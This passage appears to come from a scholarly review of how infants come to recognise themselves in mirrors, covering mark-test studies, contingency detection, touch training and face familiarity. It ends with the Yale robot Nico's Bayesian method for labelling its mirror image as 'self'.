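The same arithmetic can estimate how many children recognise themselves, including those who fail the test. If 45 per cent pass, and the five steps other than recognition each have a success rate of 90 per cent, then about 76 per cent must have recognised themselves. Nobody knows the real success rates. But if false passes are rare, the share of children who recognise their image is at least as high as the pass rate, and recognition probably begins no later than the usual age of passing. The interval between detecting contingency and recognising oneself could then be shorter than the year or so that separates the two tests.

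### A doll with a dirty face

Asendorpf and colleagues tried to find children whom the test misses. They recruited 18-month-olds in Munich and gave the classic test to the first 45. The parent secretly put a large dot of rouge below the child's right eye, then the experimenter played with the child at the mirror and asked, "Who is that?" Children passed if they tried at least once to touch the mark or the same spot on the other cheek.

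Of the 42 children who were willing to play at the mirror, 19 passed, 12 clearly did not, and 11 were ambiguous. The ambiguous children either gazed at their image for at least five seconds without moving much or trying to touch the mark, or touched their mouth or nose instead. Asendorpf and colleagues suspected that some of them recognised themselves but did not know how to respond, or did not care to.

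The next 59 children therefore saw a doll with rouge under its eye before their own test. The experimenter said that the doll had a mark, asked the child to help clean it and offered a tissue. Later, when the child had rouge on her face, the experimenter said that there was a mark. If the child still did not try to touch it, the experimenter offered her a tissue and asked her to help clean "the face", without pointing to the child or the mirror.

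| Result | Classic test (42 children) | Test with the doll (56 children) |
|---|---|---|
| Touched the mark without the request to clean | 19 (45%) | 25 (45%) |
| Touched it after the request | not asked | 9 (16%) |
| Ambiguous | 11 (26%) | 6 (11%) |
| Did not recognise the image | 12 (29%) | 16 (29%) |

The pass rate rose from 45 to 61 per cent, and the share of ambiguous cases fell by more than half. Asendorpf and colleagues conclude that the classic test produces false negatives. But a difference this large in the pattern of results could easily arise by chance (p = .11). They also ran all the classic tests first, so anything that changed during the study could have affected the comparison.

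The nine late passes are better evidence because they do not depend on comparing the two groups. Each of these children had seen the mark and heard about it, but touched it only after a direct request. The classic test includes no such request, so they would presumably have failed it. The doll alone did not increase the share who passed unprompted, which suggests that the request led these children to touch the mark.

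The request may have prompted the children to wipe their faces because they had just wiped a doll's. Asendorpf and colleagues reply that a child who did not understand the image would have found it simplest to wipe the mirror. That is reasonable, but they could have tested it by marking the doll, leaving some children's faces clean and then asking those children to clean "the face". If few of them had wiped the place below the eye, the late passes would be more convincing. The experiment makes it likely that the classic test misses some children who recognise themselves, but it does not give a reliable estimate of how many.

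### Finding the spot on one's own skin

Some of the children in Munich with ambiguous results touched their nose or mouth when the mark was below the eye. They may have known that something was on their face but not exactly where. An infant can't see her own face directly, so she has to learn its layout in some other way.

Leed, Chinn and Lockman (2019), in *Reaching to the Self*, put small vibrating targets on the heads and arms of 78 infants between 7 and 21 months old and tested whether they could reach them. Older infants were better at reaching the targets, and infants who located the target by eye were more likely to reach it. Infants mostly used the hand on the same side for targets on the head, but the opposite hand for targets on an arm, because an arm cannot bend far enough to touch itself there.

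Infants begin learning to reach for touches on the face in their first year. In *Development of Infant Reaching Strategies to Tactile Targets on the Face*, Chinn, Noonan and colleagues (2019) followed infants from just under two months to eleven months of age. About every other week, they applied a vibrating target to eight places, including the temples, ears, chin and corners of the mouth. As the infants grew older, they became more likely to reach the target with a hand instead of touching it to an upper arm or the chair. Infants also learn to find targets around the mouth before those on the ears and temples, so where the experimenter puts the mark may affect how hard the test is.

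A one-year-old who can find a buzzing disc on her forehead may still be unable to find a spot of rouge there. The disc stimulates the skin she has to reach, but she cannot feel the rouge, so she has to translate its position in the mirror image into a position on her face. Difficulty choosing where to touch might therefore hold back a typical 15-month-old, but difficulty moving her hand to her face probably does not. Chinn, Noonan and colleagues examined this possibility in *Tactile localization promotes infant self-recognition in the mirror-mark test* (2024), in which infants practised touching buzzing targets before the mark test.

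### Children in rural Kenya

The Munich children who failed were 18 months old, so most of them may not yet have learned to recognise themselves. *Cultural Variations in Children's Mirror Self-Recognition* (Broesch, Callaghan and colleagues, 2011) reports a simplified mark test of 82 Kenyan children between 18 months and six years old. According to Parishar and colleagues, only two passed or showed any orientation towards the mark. It is much harder to believe that most of these children had not yet learned to recognise themselves.

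Broesch and colleagues then tested children in several other countries. Most of the Canadian and American children spontaneously responded to the mark on themselves, but markedly fewer did at the rural sites outside the West. In *Explaining cross-cultural variation in mirror self-recognition*, Cebioğlu and Broesch (2021) also describe systematic differences between 18 and 24 months, when Western children are just beginning to pass. In 2012, Kärtner and co-workers found that toddlers in German and Indian cities passed at higher rates than toddlers in Indian and Cameroonian villages.

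Broesch and colleagues do not think the Kenyan children failed to recognise themselves. They suggest the results may instead reflect cultural differences in autonomy, meaning how far adults encourage children to act on their own initiative. A child who usually waits for an adult's lead could see the mark, know it is on her own face and leave it alone, stopping at the fourth step.

Parishar and colleagues mention another explanation, that the children had less early experience of mirrors. The evidence on this is mixed. Priel and de Schonen reported in 1986 that children who lived in tents in rural Israel without mirrors recognised themselves at about the same age as children in towns. Gallup and Povinelli objected that the children could have seen themselves in hubcaps, chrome bumpers and other shiny surfaces. Edison found that the amount of mirror exposure did not affect when children began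 to pass, but every child in that sample had some experience of mirrors, so the finding is weak evidence about children with almost none.

The autonomy explanation fits the age range better, since it is hard to see why a six-year-old would need years to get used to a mirror. It is still speculative, but the doll procedure would test it fairly directly, because an adult explicitly invites the child to clean the face. If most of the Kenyan children then wiped off the mark, their earlier restraint would have been due to manners or expectations. Until someone tries this, the Kenyan result is a strong reason not to treat failure as evidence that a child lacks self-recognition, but we can infer little from it about what the children were thinking.

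### Non-recognisers who notice that someone is copying them

Most 12-month-olds do not touch the mark in the mark test. Yet Asendorpf and colleagues report that Lewis and Brooks-Gunn found most children of that age already play contingently at a mirror, repeating particular actions while they watch the image closely. This suggests that children don't fail simply because they have not yet noticed, or no longer notice, that the image does whatever they do, although failing might still have some connection with contingency.

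Asendorpf and colleagues tested whether 18-month-olds would notice a different contingency, the one between their own actions and an adult's. The room contained pairs of toys. For up to five minutes, whenever the child picked up a toy, the experimenter picked up the matching one and copied the child's actions, posture and sounds.

A child who notices that an adult is copying them may test this by switching actions to see whether the adult follows. Asendorpf and colleagues counted a period as testing if it lasted at least 20 seconds and contained at least four different actions in a row with the same type of toy. The child also had to look at the experimenter at least every five seconds, and within three seconds of each change of action.

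By this measure, 57 per cent of the children who had passed the mark test tested the experimenter, as did 56 per cent of those who had clearly failed. During the first such period, the children who had passed varied their actions faster, making about 10.5 different actions a minute compared with 8.0 for those who had failed. They may have tested more intensively, but Asendorpf and colleagues urge caution because the groups did not differ significantly in any other aspect of the testing.

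The Munich study did not include an adult who played without copying, so some of the apparent testing may have been ordinary lively play. Meltzoff had made that comparison with 14-month-olds, and observers judged that children facing an adult who copied them did more testing than children facing an adult who did something else. The children in Munich therefore probably noticed the copying. However, the sample had so few clear failures that the nearly identical percentages cannot exclude a moderate difference between the children who passed the mark test and those who failed.

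The groups did differ when the experimenter started an activity and invited the child to join in. Seventeen of the 51 children who had passed kept up the imitation for more than ten seconds, compared with only one of the 27 who had failed. Asendorpf and colleagues think that both passing and sustained imitation draw on an ability to represent more than the immediate situation. But they accept that children who pass might simply be more sociable, and so more interested in both faces and shared games.

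On either explanation, children who pass the mark test also behave differently away from the mirror, so the test probably does not divide children at random. The evidence from copying suggests that the ability to detect contingency does not separate those who pass from those who fail. At 18 months, many children who leave the rouge on their faces can already tell that what another person does depends on what they do.

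## Studies that connect the two abilities

Detecting contingency does not seem to be enough to pass the mark test, but it might help a child pass it. An infant who notices that the baby in the mirror moves exactly as she does could use this to work out that the face is hers, and so learn what she looks like. Contingency detection would then be a precursor of mirror self-recognition. It might instead be one of several abilities a child uses at the mirror, without determining when she first succeeds. Or the two abilities might develop independently.

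### Infants followed into their third year

Klein-Radukic and Zmyj looked for a precursor of self-recognition by following 113 children from 6 to 26 months of age. At 6 and 9 months, the infants could look at either a perfectly contingent view or a noncontingent one. At 18 months, they took one mirror test for the face and another for the legs. At 26 months, they took a video version of the face test and a further leg test.

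Klein-Radukic and Zmyj scored the infants' looking in two ways. They defined contingency preference as looking longer at the noncontingent view and contingency detection as looking longer at either view, so an infant who favoured the live view also counted as telling the two apart. Scoring detection separately keeps opposite preferences from cancelling out, but an infant who simply likes the left-hand screen may also count as detecting the contingency.

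Neither score predicted whether a child later recognised herself in a mirror or on a monitor. Klein-Radukic and Zmyj take this as support for psychologist Doris Bischof-Köhler's argument that self-recognition emerges independently of experience with contingencies. The study included more than a hundred children, but its result is weaker evidence against contingency detection being a precursor of self-recognition than the sample size suggests, mainly because of the early measure.

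### How an unreliable score hides a connection

The reliability of a measure is roughly the correlation between two sets of scores when researchers measure the same people twice and nothing about them has changed. A good set of bathroom scales has a reliability close to 1. Tossing a coin for each child would have a reliability of 0. Low reliability pulls any correlation towards zero:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

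Since a true correlation cannot be greater than 1, the observed correlation cannot exceed the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, except by chance in a particular sample. This limit assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated, which seems reasonable for tests about a year apart.

The table shows what researchers could expect from 113 children at different reliabilities of the looking score. It assumes two invented figures: a true correlation of 0.5 between contingency detection and mirror self-recognition, which would be strong by the standards of developmental psychology, and a reliability of 0.7 for the mark test.

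| Reliability of the looking score | Highest possible correlation | Expected correlation | Chance of a statistically significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 89% |
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 60% |
| 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 29% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% |

At a reliability of 0.10, researchers would miss a strong connection about seven times in ten. Scoring the mark test as pass or fail would usually make the connection even harder to find.

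A later paper by the same two psychologists gives some reason to suspect that the scores have low reliability. *Infants' sense of self revisited*, which TU Dortmund lists as the work of Zmyj and Klein-Radukic, reports that an infant's preference in one session did not predict its preference in the next. That finding concerned one task with a delayed picture, and the scores in the longitudinal study may be steadier. The correlation between infants' scores at six and nine months would give a rough estimate of their reliability. Unless that correlation is reasonably high, the null result is compatible with anything from no connection between the two abilities to a fairly strong one.

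### An ability that every infant has

A perfectly reliable score for contingency detection might still fail to predict self-recognition, even if self-recognition depends on that ability. Similarly, children need to hear to learn to speak in the ordinary way, but among children with normal hearing, small differences in hearing probably don't predict who will say a first word soonest.

Nearly all infants may be able to detect contingency by about five months. If so, differences between them at six and nine months will mostly reflect what they find interesting to watch. Those differences could be unrelated to later self-recognition even if children must be able to detect contingency before they can recognise themselves. The longitudinal result therefore counts against the idea that infants who respond more strongly to contingency recognise themselves sooner, but it does not show that children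 could recognise themselves without being able to detect contingency.

Researchers could instead vary how much contingency infants experience. *Two Weeks of Mirror Exposure Enhances Sensorimotor Cortex Activation* reports a preregistered study in which four-month-olds played daily with a toy mirror for two weeks, while control infants played with the same toy without the mirror. Mirror play did not increase facial mimicry, the subject of the experiment, but it did increase activation of the sensorimotor cortex when the infants watched other babies' faces.

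Giving two such groups the mark test in their second year would show whether early mirror play makes self-recognition appear earlier. But most control infants would see themselves in the bathroom mirror anyway, so two extra weeks of mirror play might make no difference even if some experience of contingency were essential.

### Responsive and unresponsive adults

In *A longitudinal study of the emerging self*, Kristen-Antonow, Sodian and colleagues (2015) asked whether infants' reactions to contingency between people predict self-recognition. They recruited 89 children in Munich and tested them four times, but missed visits, fussiness and camera faults left only 39 to 51 children for the main correlations.

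At nine months, the infants took part in a still-face task. An experimenter chatted and laughed with the infant for 30 seconds, then looked at it with a blank face for another 30. In another phase, the experimenter turned away, still blank-faced, towards an object beside the infant. Infants typically smile and look less at an adult who stops responding, and they may babble or wave to get the adult to respond again. Kristen-Antonow and colleagues recorded which of these reactions each infant showed.

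When the infants were 12 months old, two experimenters sat opposite each infant with identical toys. One copied the infant's actions, and the other performed a different action but started and stopped when the infant did. Because both adults matched the infant's timing, the infant could identify the imitator only by the form of the actions. Infants scored points for looking or smiling more at the imitator, and for testing the imitator more often with sudden movements.

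At 24 months, 68 per cent of the children passed the mark test. At just over four years, they took a delayed version. During a game, an experimenter secretly put a sticker on the child's forehead, and the child watched a video of the game about two minutes after it ended.

| Earlier measure | Correlation with the mark test at 24 months | Correlation with the delayed test at 4 years |
|---|---|---|
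| Looks less at an unresponsive adult (9 months) | .29 (significant) | −.03 |
| Smiles less at an unresponsive adult (9 months) | .15 | .01 |
| Tries to win the adult back (9 months) | .01 | .01 |
| Responds more to an imitator (12 months) | .09 | .36 (significant) |
| Passes the mark test (24 months) | – | .26 (p < .10) |

Kristen-Antonow and colleagues infer two pathways, one from noticing a break in contingency at nine months to recognising oneself at two years, and another from noticing imitation at 12 months to recognising an earlier self at four years. They relate this to the idea that infants use other people as a kind of mirror.

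The evidence for two pathways is rather thin. The infant measures yield eight correlations with the later tests, and if these were independent, at least one would reach significance by chance about one time in three. When Kristen-Antonow and colleagues entered all four infant measures and gender into one analysis, looking less at the unresponsive adult was associated with 9.6 times the odds of passing the mark test. Their figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.2 to 79, so the true effect could be trivial.

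The looking score may also not measure sensitivity to contingency. An adult with a still face stops smiling and talking as well as responding to the infant, so the infant may look away because the face has become dull. When the experimenter turned towards the object, an infant who followed that look would also have spent less time looking at the experimenter. A better comparison would be an adult who keeps smiling and talking, but at moments unrelated to what the infant does.

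There is more evidence that noticing an imitator and passing the mark test are unconnected. Kristen-Antonow and colleagues cite Agnetta and Rochat, who found that awareness of being copied at 14 months did not predict passing the mark test at 18 months. At 18 months, children who passed the mark test and those who clearly failed it tested an adult who was copying them about equally often. So three sets of results suggest that children who are quick to notice imitation are not especially likely to pass.

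Kristen-Antonow and colleagues also mention a comparison in which German mothers responded more contingently to their infants than Nso mothers in Cameroon, and the German toddlers passed the mirror test more often. The two groups differ in so many other ways, including what adults expect of children, that we cannot attribute the difference in pass rates to the mothers' contingency.

### Mistakes at 12 months

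A child who passes the mark test must notice that something on her face should not be there. Gal and Begus (2025), in *Developing a conscious mind*, looked for an early form of error detection that might contribute to this ability.

In one study, 124 infants aged 12 months played a matching game while researchers recorded the electrical activity of their brains. Each infant saw two cards face up and one face down, turned over the third by looking at it, and then matched it with one of the others. After a wrong choice, the recordings showed an error-related negativity, a brief electrical signal that follows mistakes. Six months later, the infants took the mirror test. Only the group that passed had shown a significant signal at 12 months (p = .008).

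Gal and Begus suggest that self-awareness may develop from an early ability to detect errors. But their conference abstract does not report a direct comparison between those who passed the mirror test and those who did not, and a significant result in only one group does not establish a difference between the groups. For example, if the signal averaged 2.0 units among those who passed and 1.0 among the others, each with a standard error of 0.75, it would be significant in the first group (p = .008) but not in the second (p = .18). Yet a difference this large between the groups could easily arise by chance (p = .35).

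If the connection is real, it involves a different ability from the one in the leg videos. The infants in the matching game compared a choice with the correct answer, whereas infants watching their legs compare a movement they feel with one they see. Both groups compare something with what they expect, so the two abilities might share a mechanism, but that is speculation.

### Practice with vibrating discs

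Following children over time can show only that two abilities are correlated. Chinn and colleagues gave some children extra practice at finding a spot on their own face, one of the skills involved in the mark test, to test whether that skill helps children pass.

UT Austin's *First Recognition of Self in the Mirror Is Spurred by Touch* describes the procedure. Starting when the children were about 14 months old, the researchers put small vibrating discs on their foreheads and cheeks. The children reached up and touched the discs. The researchers then turned the children to face a mirror and watched them reach again. Afterwards the children took the mark test, which they could pass by looking in the mirror and either touching the mark or saying a word such as their name or "me". The researchers saw each child monthly until the child passed or reached 21 months.

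Children who practised with discs recognised themselves earlier than children in two control groups who did not, according to the abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Touch and See*. One was a longitudinal control group, and the other was matched to the trained children in age.

The longitudinal group is particularly important because Edison found that children improve on the mark test just by taking it repeatedly. According to UT Austin, control children had the same exposure to the laboratory and its mirrors but no discs, so repeated visits alone should not explain the trained children's advantage.

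UT Austin reports that the trained children recognised themselves about two months earlier on average than the typical age, rather than two months earlier than the control groups. Typical ages vary with the sample and the criterion for passing, so the comparison with the control groups gives stronger evidence that practice helped than the two-month figure gives for how much it helped. Practice began at about 14 months and children usually pass at about 18, so it could hardly have brought success forward by more than about four months. Two months would be a large part of that, but would account for only a small part of the year or so between detecting contingency and passing the mark test.

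During practice, a child learned to bring her hand to a disc she felt on her cheek. At the mirror, she also saw a disc on a face while she felt it buzz in the corresponding place, and saw a hand reach the disc just as she felt her own hand reach it. She may have passed the mirror test earlier because her aim improved, or because she learned which place in the mirror corresponded to which place on her skin. Or she may have acquired a habit of touching her face whenever she saw something on it in a mirror.

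Chinn and colleagues call mirror self-recognition a "perception-action achievement" that builds on reaching for places on the body. *Self-recognition* (2024), a commentary in the same journal, says the result reveals the perceptual and motor foundations of conceptual self-knowledge. The habit explanation would undermine this claim, since touching one's face out of habit requires no concept of oneself. But practice with discs would be unlikely to teach a child to say "me", so it would help to know how many of the trained children passed by speaking.

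Another useful comparison would be a group that practises with the discs but without a mirror. UT Austin's *Self Recognition and Tactile Guidance* reports that infants learn to find touches on their bodies faster after simple practice with gentle touches at known places, so touch practice alone seems to improve children's aim. If practising with the discs without a mirror helped children succeed just as early, poor aim would be the likely reason that many 15-month-olds fail. If the discs helped only in front of a mirror, the children would probably be learning how the image relates to their bodies, and the match between felt and seen movement could well be part of that.

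### Familiarity with one's own face

A mirror shows an infant both how she is moving and what she looks like. Bahrick and colleagues separated the two by using recordings, which show an infant's features but not her current movements. Each infant watched a film of her own face beside one of another baby of the same age. All the babies wore yellow bibs against a black background. The infants saw both moving and still images of the faces, from several angles.

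At eight months, 27 of 32 infants looked longer at the other baby, as did 16 of 24 at five months. Two-month-olds showed no sign of telling the faces apart. Three-month-olds showed no overall preference, but they looked longer at the other baby in the second half of the session. This preference came mainly from infants who saw the still faces after watching the moving ones. Bahrick and colleagues conclude that infants recognise their own features by three months, but the evidence at five and eight months is much stronger.

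The infants most likely learned these features from mirrors. According to their parents, 60 per cent of the two-month-olds and 83 per cent of the three-month-olds saw themselves in a mirror at least daily. Bahrick and colleagues suggest that infants identify the face as their own through contingency. From birth, a baby sees her hand move as she feels it move, and in a mirror she could find the same perfect match between the unfamiliar face's movements and her own. She could then remember the features and recognise them in a photograph, where nothing moves.

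This is the clearest account of how contingency detection could be a precursor of self-recognition, but Bahrick and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish it. An infant who sees the same baby in the bathroom mirror every morning will get to know that baby's face, whether or not she realises it is hers. In the experiment, she might look at the other baby just because the face is new.

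On either explanation, most infants have two of the apparent requirements for self-recognition by about eight months. They detect the match between felt and seen movement, and they are familiar with their own face. Yet most will not touch a mark for about another ten months. The delay therefore can't be due to lacking either ability, although infants may not yet have connected the two.

### Features and touch at 18 months

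If children learn that a familiar face is their own at around the time they pass the mark test, their interest in that face might also change then. Filippetti and Tsakiris describe a longitudinal study in which Nielsen, Dissanayake and Kashima (2003) showed infants aged 9 to 24 months recordings of their own face and another infant's. The infants preferred their own face only when they began to recognize themselves in the mirror, and those who passed the mark test showed this preference in the same session.

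Filippetti and Tsakiris found almost the opposite. They showed each of 26 infants, aged 18 months, photographs of the infant and a peer side by side on a screen. A hand in the display stroked both faces on the cheek every six seconds, while an experimenter brushed the infant's own cheek either at the same moments or three seconds later. The infants then took the mark test.

| Mark test | Infants | Looked longer at own face | Looked longer at the other face |
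|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| Failed | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The infants who failed the mirror test looked significantly longer at themselves, and those who passed had no significant preference. Whether the strokes were synchronous made no difference to either group. Filippetti and Tsakiris suggest that infants who have not yet passed are still learning what they look like, while those who pass know their own faces well enough to attend to others. They conclude that facial features may matter more than synchrony just before children begin to recognise themselves.

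Their explanation is plausible, but Nielsen and colleagues' result would have been just as easy to explain on its own, since a child who has discovered that a face is hers might well want to look at it more. The two studies used different displays, moving faces in one and stroked photographs in the other, and such details can affect the direction of a preference. Both studies suggest that interest in one's own face changes around the time of passing the mirror test. It is hard to conclude more than that, because their results are opposite and one of them tested only 26 infants.

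A bigger problem with the conclusion about synchrony is that the hand stroked both faces at the same moments, so if one face matched the touch on the infant's cheek, the other did too. Filippetti and Tsakiris expected synchrony to make an infant more interested in a face she already knew, and it might have, but she could not use it to work out which face was hers. The experiment therefore can't show that infants rely more on features than on contingency to identify themselves. It also involved no movement by the infant. The experimenters excluded 23 further infants who were more interested in the brush than in the screen, and the brush may have distracted some of the others too.

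A fairer test would put the cues in conflict, for example by having a stranger's face copy the child's movements while her own face moves independently. Filippetti and Tsakiris suggest that virtual reality might make such experiments possible. They also cite experiments with adults in which stroking a person's face in time with someone else's led the person to accept part of the other face as her own. Adults already know what they look like, so synchronous cues evidently still matter after a person has learned her own features.

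### Delayed video

Another way to test whether children need live contingency is to remove it once they can pass the mirror test. Povinelli, Landau and Perilloux (1996) did this with children aged two, three and four. According to Filippetti and Tsakiris, the children watched a video of themselves from three minutes earlier with a sticker on them, and only the four-year-olds reached for the sticker in significant numbers.

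Even four-year-olds find this hard. In Kristen-Antonow and colleagues' version, the experimenter asked up to three questions, first who was in the video, then what the sticker was, and finally where it was now. A child who reached for the sticker before any question scored 4, and one who never reached for it scored 0. The average was 1.8, so a typical child did not reach for the sticker until the experimenter had asked about it.

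Most children pass the mark test at a mirror by two, about two years before they pass with an old video. One explanation is that younger children identify their image largely by seeing it move as they do, which it doesn't in an old video. But the delay also makes the task harder in other ways. A three-year-old may know that she is the child in the video without realising that the sticker must still be on her head, since things that were on a child's face a few minutes ago often aren't there any more.

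Children also have trouble with video in general. Kristen-Antonow and colleagues describe an experiment in which young children had difficulty using a delayed video to learn about a surprising object in the room that had nothing to do with them. They add that children do much worse on the mark test with live video than with a mirror. Live video preserves the timing of every movement, so lost contingency can't explain that drop.

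Miyazaki and Hiraki (2006) provide more direct evidence about contingency. Filippetti and Tsakiris report that this study extended the work with delayed video and found that children recognised themselves more easily when they could experience the relation between their own actions and what they saw. This suggests that contingency still helps children who are old enough to know their own features. Its absence probably explains some of the difficulty with old recordings, but the general problems with video make it hard to say how much.

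### Precursor, ingredient or independent development

The evidence best supports the view that contingency detection is one part of self-recognition. Children recognise themselves more easily when the image responds to them, and synchronous touch can alter even an adult's sense of which face is their own. Other factors plainly contribute too, since infants detect contingency long before they pass the mirror test, and practice at reaching for the face seems to help them pass earlier.

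The case that contingency detection is a precursor to mirror self-recognition rests mainly on Bahrick and colleagues' argument that an infant learns whose face is in the mirror by noticing that its movements match her own. This may be the usual way of learning whose face it is, but she may also have other clues. Her father may point at the mirror and say her name, or she may see his reflection holding a baby while she feels him holding her.

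Independent development is more plausible as a claim about timing than about what children use at the mirror. People need to see to drive, but they don't start driving at 17 because their eyesight has just matured. Likewise, a toddler may use contingency to identify her reflection even if she first passes the mirror test at 18 months because some other ability has developed. That would explain why infants' responses to contingency do not predict self-recognition, but so would the unreliability of the looking scores.

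Kollakowski's (2024) doctoral thesis, *The implicit self in infancy*, finds insufficient evidence that infants have even an implicit self. Researchers may instead have observed infants sorting perceptual information without yet linking it to themselves, and Kollakowski suggests that the self may be a linguistic and social construct. On this account, a six-month-old would have a category for things that move exactly as she does, but would need another year or so, and probably other people, to discover that she is what belongs in it.

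## Robots that identify their image by contingency

Nico is a humanoid robot at Yale University. Its program sorts the objects in front of its camera into groups, one of which, named "self" by the programmers, consists of objects that move when Nico's motors run. On Kollakowski's account, a six-month-old has much the same kind of category.

The computer scientist Brian Scassellati and his colleagues built Nico with a head, an upper body and an arm in the proportions of a one-year-old child. They gave it two methods, one after the other, for finding itself in a mirror.

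### A learned time window

Michel, Gold and Scassellati published the first method in 2004. It relies on the short delay between a command to the arm's motors and the camera registering movement. *Learning About the Self and Others Through Contingency* (Gold and Scassellati, 2005) describes how the robot Nico learns this delay by moving its arm at random while nobody else is present. The program measures the time from each command until a new patch of motion appears in the image. It then discards the most extreme 5 per cent of these times and keeps the range of the rest as a time window.

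The measured delays averaged about 600 milliseconds and varied by almost 400 milliseconds. The window hardly changed after about 20 measurements, or roughly two minutes. From then on, the program labelled any patch of motion that first appeared within the window as "self". A reflection starts to move at the same moment as the arm, so the method works in a mirror without any information about mirrors or the arm's shape.

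Other things can also start to move within the window, and a single well-timed movement can be enough to mislead the program. When Gold and Scassellati asked a woman to shake her hand as soon as she saw Nico move, the program labelled some part of her hand "self" in 15 of 44 trials. The program also applied this label only to parts that were moving at the time, so Gold and Scassellati said in 2005 that Nico would not pass the mark test.

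### Three models of a moving object

Gold and Scassellati (2007) replaced the single judgement with a running comparison in *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"*. About nine times a second, the program records whether each object it is tracking is moving and whether Nico's motors are running. It then calculates how well each of three models explains the whole sequence of observations so far.

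- **Inanimate:** the object moves only by accident, for example because someone drops it or because noise in the camera looks like motion. The chance of motion is the same in every frame.
- **Self:** the chance of motion depends on whether Nico's motors are running.
- **Animate other:** the chance of motion depends on whether someone else's "motors" are running, which Nico cannot observe.

Let M stand for whether the object moves in a given frame and Φ (phi) for whether Nico's motors are running. The likelihood of the self model after *t* frames is a simple product:

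L(self) = P(M₁ | Φ₁) × P(M₂ | Φ₂) × … × P(Mₜ | Φₜ)

Each factor is the probability of what the camera registered, given what the motors were doing. The inanimate model is a similar product, but its factors don't depend on the motors.

The animate-other model needs an extra step because the program has to estimate the hidden motor activity. If *p* is the current probability that the other person's motors are running, the probability of seeing motion is

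p × P(motion | motors on) + (1 − p) × P(motion | motors off)

After each frame, the program raises *p* if the object moved and lowers it if the object stayed still. It also allows for the chance that the person has just started or stopped moving. Gold and Scassellati based this model's numbers on Nico itself, assuming that the camera is about as likely to detect a person's movement as the robot's own. They accept that people move differently from Nico, but argue that a rough model of other people is good enough because the main difference is whether the motion depends on Nico's motors.

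Finally, the program multiplies each likelihood by a prior probability (0.8 for inanimate and 0.1 for each of the other two) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

### Four minutes of learning

The program also has to learn how often the robot's arm appears to move when the motors are on and when they are off. Gold and Scassellati started each probability at 0.5, which they call an implausible value, and gave that guess the weight of about three seconds of data. Nico then watched its own arm for four minutes without a mirror. The arm swept for about one second roughly every five seconds. Nobody labeled the arm for the program, and the camera also picked up light fixtures and students walking past in the hall.

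To estimate how often "self" moves when the motors are on, the program counts the frames in which each object moves with the motors on, giving more weight to objects it already rates as likely to be "self". At first the arm gets no extra weight. But it moves with the motors more often than the lights or the students do, so the estimate for motion with the motors on gradually rises above the estimate for motion with them off. The arm then fits the self model slightly better than other objects do and receives more weight, which refines the estimates further.

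After four minutes, the estimates had settled at roughly these values:

- the probability of motion when the motors are on was 0.73;
- the probability of motion when the motors are off was 0.11;
- the probability of random motion in an inanimate object was 0.02.

The first figure corresponds to Watson's forward index. If the motors run for a fifth of the time, the backward index is about 0.62, since the camera registers many movements while the motors are off. Counted frame by frame, Nico's own arm therefore looks less contingent than the parent in the earlier invented example, who scored 0.80 on both indices. The arm scored lower because it often left the camera's view, the program sometimes lost track of it, and the motors took a moment to reach a visible speed. A robot with ordinary cameras cannot require a perfect match before it labels something "self". Nico's program only needs the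 self model to explain the motion better than the other two models do.

### The odds after one frame and after two

The learned values give the factor by which each frame multiplies the odds of self over inanimate.

| In one frame | Probability under "self" | Probability under "inanimate" | Odds of self over inanimate change by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors on, object moves | 0.73 | 0.02 | × 36.5 |
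| Motors on, object still | 0.27 | 0.98 | × 0.28 |
| Motors off, object moves | 0.11 | 0.02 | × 5.5 |
| Motors off, object still | 0.89 | 0.98 | × 0.91 |

If an object appears and moves in one frame while Nico's motors are running, multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.1 × 0.73 = 0.073 for self and 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 for inanimate, so the odds are about 4.6 to 1 for self. A second such frame multiplies the odds by 36.5, to about 167 to 1. Less than a quarter of a second of matching motion is therefore enough to outweigh a prior that favoured inanimate by 8 to 1.

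Multiplying the factors in this way assumes that, once we know what the motors were doing, motion in one frame does not make motion in the next any more or less likely. This is not quite true of real objects, because something that is moving now will probably still be moving a ninth of a second later. As a result, the model's confidence is too high, though its classifications may be good. If a draught stirs a curtain for three frames while Nico's motors are on, the formula gives odds of about 6,000 to 1 for self over inanimate, although only one coincidence has occurred.

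The third row of the table shows why the program needs a model of other people. Motion while Nico's motors are off should count against self, but it makes self 5.5 times more likely relative to inanimate, because the inanimate model gives motion a very low probability. With only those two models, the program would tend to label a person who moved constantly as "self". The animate-other model prevents this by giving the next frame of motion a probability of about 0.65 when someone has been moving for a while, compared with 0.11 under the self model when the motors are off.

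The odds of self over animate other rise mainly when the arm starts and stops, because a person could easily be moving throughout any given second but is less likely to start and stop exactly when Nico does. Suppose the arm moves for nine frames, rests for 36, and appears to move in exactly the frames in which the motors run. The first frame of motion after a rest then multiplies the odds by about 5.5, but the ninth multiplies them by only 1.1. Over one complete sweep and pause, the odds reach about 840 to 1.

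### The mirror and the experimenter

After the four minutes of learning, Gold and Scassellati froze the learned values so the program could not adjust them to the mirror. They then put a mirror in front of Nico while it kept moving its arm at random. In a separate test, Gold sat in front of the robot for two minutes. At times he sat almost still and checked his watch, and at other times he drank from a water bottle or juggled. He could not see how the program was classifying him.

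They repeated the whole procedure 20 times, restarting the learning from scratch each time. Each time, the program classified the mirror image as "self" after one complete arm movement and Gold as "animate other" about as quickly, and neither classification changed afterwards. Its confidence that the mirror image was "self" dipped occasionally, probably because of the slight lag before the arm visibly moved.

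The 20 repetitions are good evidence that the learning is reliable, but weaker evidence that the program can tell Nico from people in general, because the same person sat in front of the robot every time and was not trying to copy it. The program's vision system also ignored anything that had not moved since the experiment began, so it classified Nico's arm and the arm's reflection but not the head or body, even if they were in full view in the mirror.

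### Hard cases for the formula

The formula takes in so little information that one can work out its verdict for situations that Gold and Scassellati did not test.

| Situation | What the program registers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies Nico with perfect timing | Motion in the frames when the motors run | Self |
| Someone copies Nico a third of a second late | Motion that starts and stops three frames late | Animate other |
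| Nico never moves in front of a mirror | No motion and no motor activity | Inanimate |
| The mirror image is two seconds late | Motion only after the motors have stopped | Animate other |
| A stick is tied to the arm | Motion in the frames when the motors run | Self |
| A mobile is tied to the arm and swings for a further second | Motion during the sweep and for as long again | Animate other |

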